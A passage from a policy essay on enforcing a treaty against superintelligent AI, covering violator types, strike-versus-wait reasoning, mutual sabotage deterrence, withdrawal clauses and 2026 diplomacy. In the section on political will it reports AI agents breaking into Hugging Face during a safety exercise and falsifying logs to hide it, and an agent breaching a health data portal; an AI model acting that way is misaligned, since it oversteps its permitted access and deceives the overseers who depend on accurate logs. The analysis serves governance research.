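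Action requires credible evidence of activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence) in violation of the treaty. This brings back the question of motive that the consultants of 1946 had tried to remove. The draft's presumption about a developer's aim doesn't extend to undeclared chips, so the legal line is least clear in the case where governments most need to agree. A government that wanted to bomb the smelter would have to argue about what the chips were for, and the accused could say they were used for weather forecasting.

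A clear line mainly helps several governments act together. The draft lets one government act alone, so it doesn't need that coordination, but a clear line would still affect how everyone else reacted. The parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate, and they are more likely to keep that promise if they agree that the chips were there.

The promise may be weaker than it looks. The UN Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict, and it recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments would deny that training an AI system is an armed attack. A state that never joined the treaty also hasn't made the promise, and it could lawfully regard the bombing of a data center as aggression.

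Governments could also abuse the article, because any party can claim to have credible evidence and the council reviews the action only afterwards. If the council finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate, it can use the same list of measures against the attacker, but that would restrain a weak country much more than a strong one.

### Who would have to act

The treaty's procedure is the same for every country, but the burden of responding depends on the violator. The table compares three kinds of violator, each caught with an identical undeclared cluster.

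| Violator | Cost of a response | Dependence on foreign chips | Power to retaliate | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state without a powerful ally | Low | Almost total | Slight | One great power seizes or destroys the cluster |
| Middle power | Substantial, through lost trade and damaged alliances | High, though its existing chips keep working | Considerable, sometimes nuclear | Sanctions and an end to chip sales |
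| United States or China | Possibly a world economic crisis or a nuclear war | Mutual for the United States, partial and falling for China | Enormous | Protests, sabotage or a rival project |

A small state would be the easiest to deal with, unless a great power wanted to protect it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that major powers have an incentive to overlook their friends' violations, and that governments often let arms control fail by investing too little in upholding it. They credit the success of nuclear non-proliferation to the priority major powers gave it, including security guarantees for countries that complied and threats against those that didn't.

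A middle power such as India or France has a large economy, important partners and its own nuclear weapons. Suppliers could refuse to sell it more chips, and under the draft they would need the agency's permission to sell any. An embargo is a good way to stop a project from growing, but it works poorly against a run that has started, because the chips are already in the building. The smelter in the example could run for its ten months without another delivery.

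In the ten-state example, a clear line could change the outcome only if the burden of responding was moderate. Responding to a small state would probably be a lighter burden than that, and responding to a great power a far heavier one. The example therefore suggests that a clear line would matter most when the violator is a middle power.

It is hard to see a coalition doing much against the United States or China. American companies design the leading chips, and chipmakers elsewhere depend on American design software, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a very large share of advanced chips comes from Taiwan. Taiwan could in principle stop supplying the United States after a violation, but it relies on American help against China, so it would probably be among the last to impose sanctions.

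China depends on foreign chips too, though it is trying to change that. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under license. He says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because China is building its own industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If he is right, a cut-off would still hurt China, but a little less each year.

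Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO that none of them can physically enforce on the others. He expects the great powers to face only minor material pressure to comply, so their main reason to keep the agreement would be their reputation. A good reputation is valuable to a country that expects to keep trading with others, but Finke is unsure whether a country with very advanced AI would still need that trade.

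Researchers are exploring whether large training runs could require digital keys from several governments, much as some nuclear weapons need two people to launch them. Hesitation and free-riding by other governments normally help a violator, but under this system they would keep the run from starting. However, a secret cluster would probably contain chips that don't require the keys, and a great power might find a way to remove the requirement from chips that do.

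Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a cruder safeguard for an international monopoly. Its data centers would be built where any major power could threaten them with an ordinary air strike if another state took them over. This goes further than the 1946 plan to spread atomic plants across many countries, because others could destroy what one state had seized. A major power could act without a joint decision, but a great power that seized the site might defend it.

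### A breach that might succeed only once

If a country exceeds its fishing quota, others can punish it the next year, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that there may be no second chance to respond after an AI project succeeds. This makes early action more valuable, but it also raises the risk that governments will act before they understand the situation.

Suppose a threatened government would lose 100 if a secret project succeeded and 10 by destroying the site, and it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the project is real. If it strikes today, it loses 10 whether or not the suspicion is correct. If it waits two weeks for inspectors, it has to strike only if they find something. With a 5 percent risk that the strike then comes too late, waiting has an expected loss of 4.5, so the government should wait. If that risk is 50 percent, waiting has an expected loss of 18 and an immediate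 strike looks better, even though there is a 70 percent chance that the site is harmless. In this example, the two options have equal expected losses when the risk is about 23 percent.

A mistaken strike may do more harm than the example assumes. If a country fights back after a strike destroys a harmless building, and the loss from the mistake rises to 40, striking today has an expected loss of 31. The government should then wait even with a 50 percent risk of being too late. The loss from a mistake could easily be higher than 40 between two nuclear powers.

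With a clear line, governments know that an undeclared cluster would be illegal, but they still have to find out whether the smelter contains one. Faster inspections help more, because they reduce the risk of acting too late. A first response that governments can undo would also help. The draft already requires owners of declared chips to switch them off, under supervision, when the agency can't verify what they are doing. If that rule also applied to suspected sites during a dispute, a wrongly suspected owner would lose some days of computing, and a real project would lose its head start. A government's refusal to switch the power off would also be a clearer signal to the others than any satellite image.

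### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would stop each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

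If the United States came close to building a superintelligence, China would have to fear that the Americans might dominate it or lose control of the system, and vice versa. Either country would therefore rather sabotage the other's project than let it finish. It could bribe an insider to corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on the data center's power supply or cooling, or bomb the data center. Because both countries know this, neither should gain by racing ahead. Hendrycks and his coauthors believe something like this deterrence already exists. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centers far from cities.

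The idea is attractive because it requires so little of governments. Each state acts out of fear for itself, so none has to trust a rival, win a vote or persuade a reluctant ally. This is self-help, like the fallback plan of 1946, and it is the only kind of enforcement considered here that doesn't obviously fail when the violator is a great power.

Critics doubt that sabotage would deter states the way nuclear weapons do. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), question whether states could see a rival's progress well enough and whether sabotage would do more than delay a project. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer and earlier red lines than the MAIM proposal offered.

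History gives some support to both sides. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran did not start a war over it, but it replaced the machines and was soon enriching more uranium than before. Such a delay is much more useful if governments use it to negotiate than if the race resumes.

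The missing red line seems to me to be the more serious objection.

Without a treaty, each government decides privately how much progress is too much, and it may change its mind as its own project advances, so a rival can't know what limit to stay below. A treaty and the threat of sabotage could support each other. Both countries could use the register to see which data centers are lawful, and the threat would give them a reason to keep it accurate.

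Wang now leads AI development at Meta. In November 2026 he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He asked the industry to change course, which suggests he doesn't expect fear of sabotage to slow it enough.

### Leaving without a violation

A government that wants to build a forbidden system may be able to leave the treaty instead of breaking it. Most arms treaties have an exit clause like the one North Korea invoked, and the United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

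The MIRI draft lets a country leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year the country must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under the agency's supervision. After leaving, it is still subject to Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. A country that gave notice in order to build a superintelligence would have to give up the machines it needed, so it would probably keep them and argue that the treaty no longer applied. The deadline at least creates another clear threshold, since everyone could see whether the country had given up its chips by then.

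Finke recommends much easier terms. His agreement would limit the computing used to train AI for five years, while a new organization worked out when it would be safe to raise the limit. If the parties couldn't agree by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a country could leave with four months' notice, and Finke does not ask it to give up its chips.

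Finke derives the four months from the worry that a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up, in which case the members would need time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

A four-month notice period favors a country that wants to leave over those that stay. If a round of sanctions takes nine months, as in the earlier example, the remaining countries could complete one within a year's notice but not within four months. The departing country could also spend the notice period lawfully preparing its data centers, then start a large run the day after it ends.

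Making exit difficult also has drawbacks. Finke argues that governments value a way out because their view of AI may change quickly, and that a treaty that leaves them too little freedom makes violations more likely. Some governments would refuse to join. Even without a withdrawal clause, members could still sometimes leave, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after some fundamental changes of circumstances. Finke thinks a breakthrough by an outsider might qualify.

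A fixed end date has a similar weakness. Everybody knows when a five-year agreement expires, so companies that expect it to lapse can prepare for that day, and people who want the limits to end can coordinate their lobbying of governments around it.

### Political will in 2026

Several AI systems caused real trouble in 2026, but no treaty forbade what they did, so the reactions to these incidents can't show whether governments would enforce a clear international limit. They do give some idea of what governments and companies were willing to give up without one.

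VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two of the incidents. Nearly 700 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in. The agents ran on OpenAI's models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

The companies responded partly by slowing down. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models. On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Such delays are expensive, so they are better evidence of concern than a speech. But each company chose the length of its own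 pause and could end it at will. Accepting a delay after one's own system has misbehaved is also quite different from accepting losses to stop someone else's system.

In late September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. A company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

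The United States and China went a little further with each other. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). At their Washington summit in September, they agreed on a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*; Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). In a November speech, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (quoted in Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

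The channel already needs its own threshold, because the two governments must decide which incidents to report. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger is close to a qualitative line, whereas Chan's would leave each government to decide what counts as serious. Reporting every break-in might produce too many messages, but it would be harder for a government to explain away a failure to report.

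The same ambiguity appears in the agreement on military AI that Bessent announced after the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne reports that he said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and at another that no "major" operation should begin without a human. The first version would apply to every such decision, while the second would require someone to decide which operations are major. Neither government has explained how the other could check that it was complying.

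Little of this prepares the two countries to punish a violation. Bessent has spoken of uncontrollable agents and of keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Those aims would suit a non-proliferation club and don't involve either country giving up its own frontier AI.

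The United States has been more willing to act alone than with other countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. At the summit, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role.

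At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. In a message to the meeting, President Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that accepting its principles should be a condition of market access (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports both statements).

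Macron's condition would reward only those who take part, which would reduce the temptation to free-ride. It would need the support of large markets to have much effect.

Advocates of a ban think waiting for better politics is dangerous. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the AI race, welcomed world leaders' calls for coordination at the UN in September but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Legislators in the United States and Britain have started to propose bills that would ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). A national ban would give a government a law to enforce at home and might make an international ban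 easier to propose, though it would not bind anybody abroad.

Skeptics reply that the leading countries won't accept such limits from each other. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to freeze the race. Amodei supports slowing down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

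Much of this disagreement depends on how dangerous governments believe the technology is. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both thought that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its makers, they would see much to gain from stopping a violation and little from committing one. They would then accept much greater losses to respond to a violation, and even a great power might back down when caught. Advocates can point out that such beliefs sometimes change quickly after a disaster or a near miss. For now, Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", and a president who believes that is unlikely to risk a trade war, let alone a military conflict, over a smelter full of chips.
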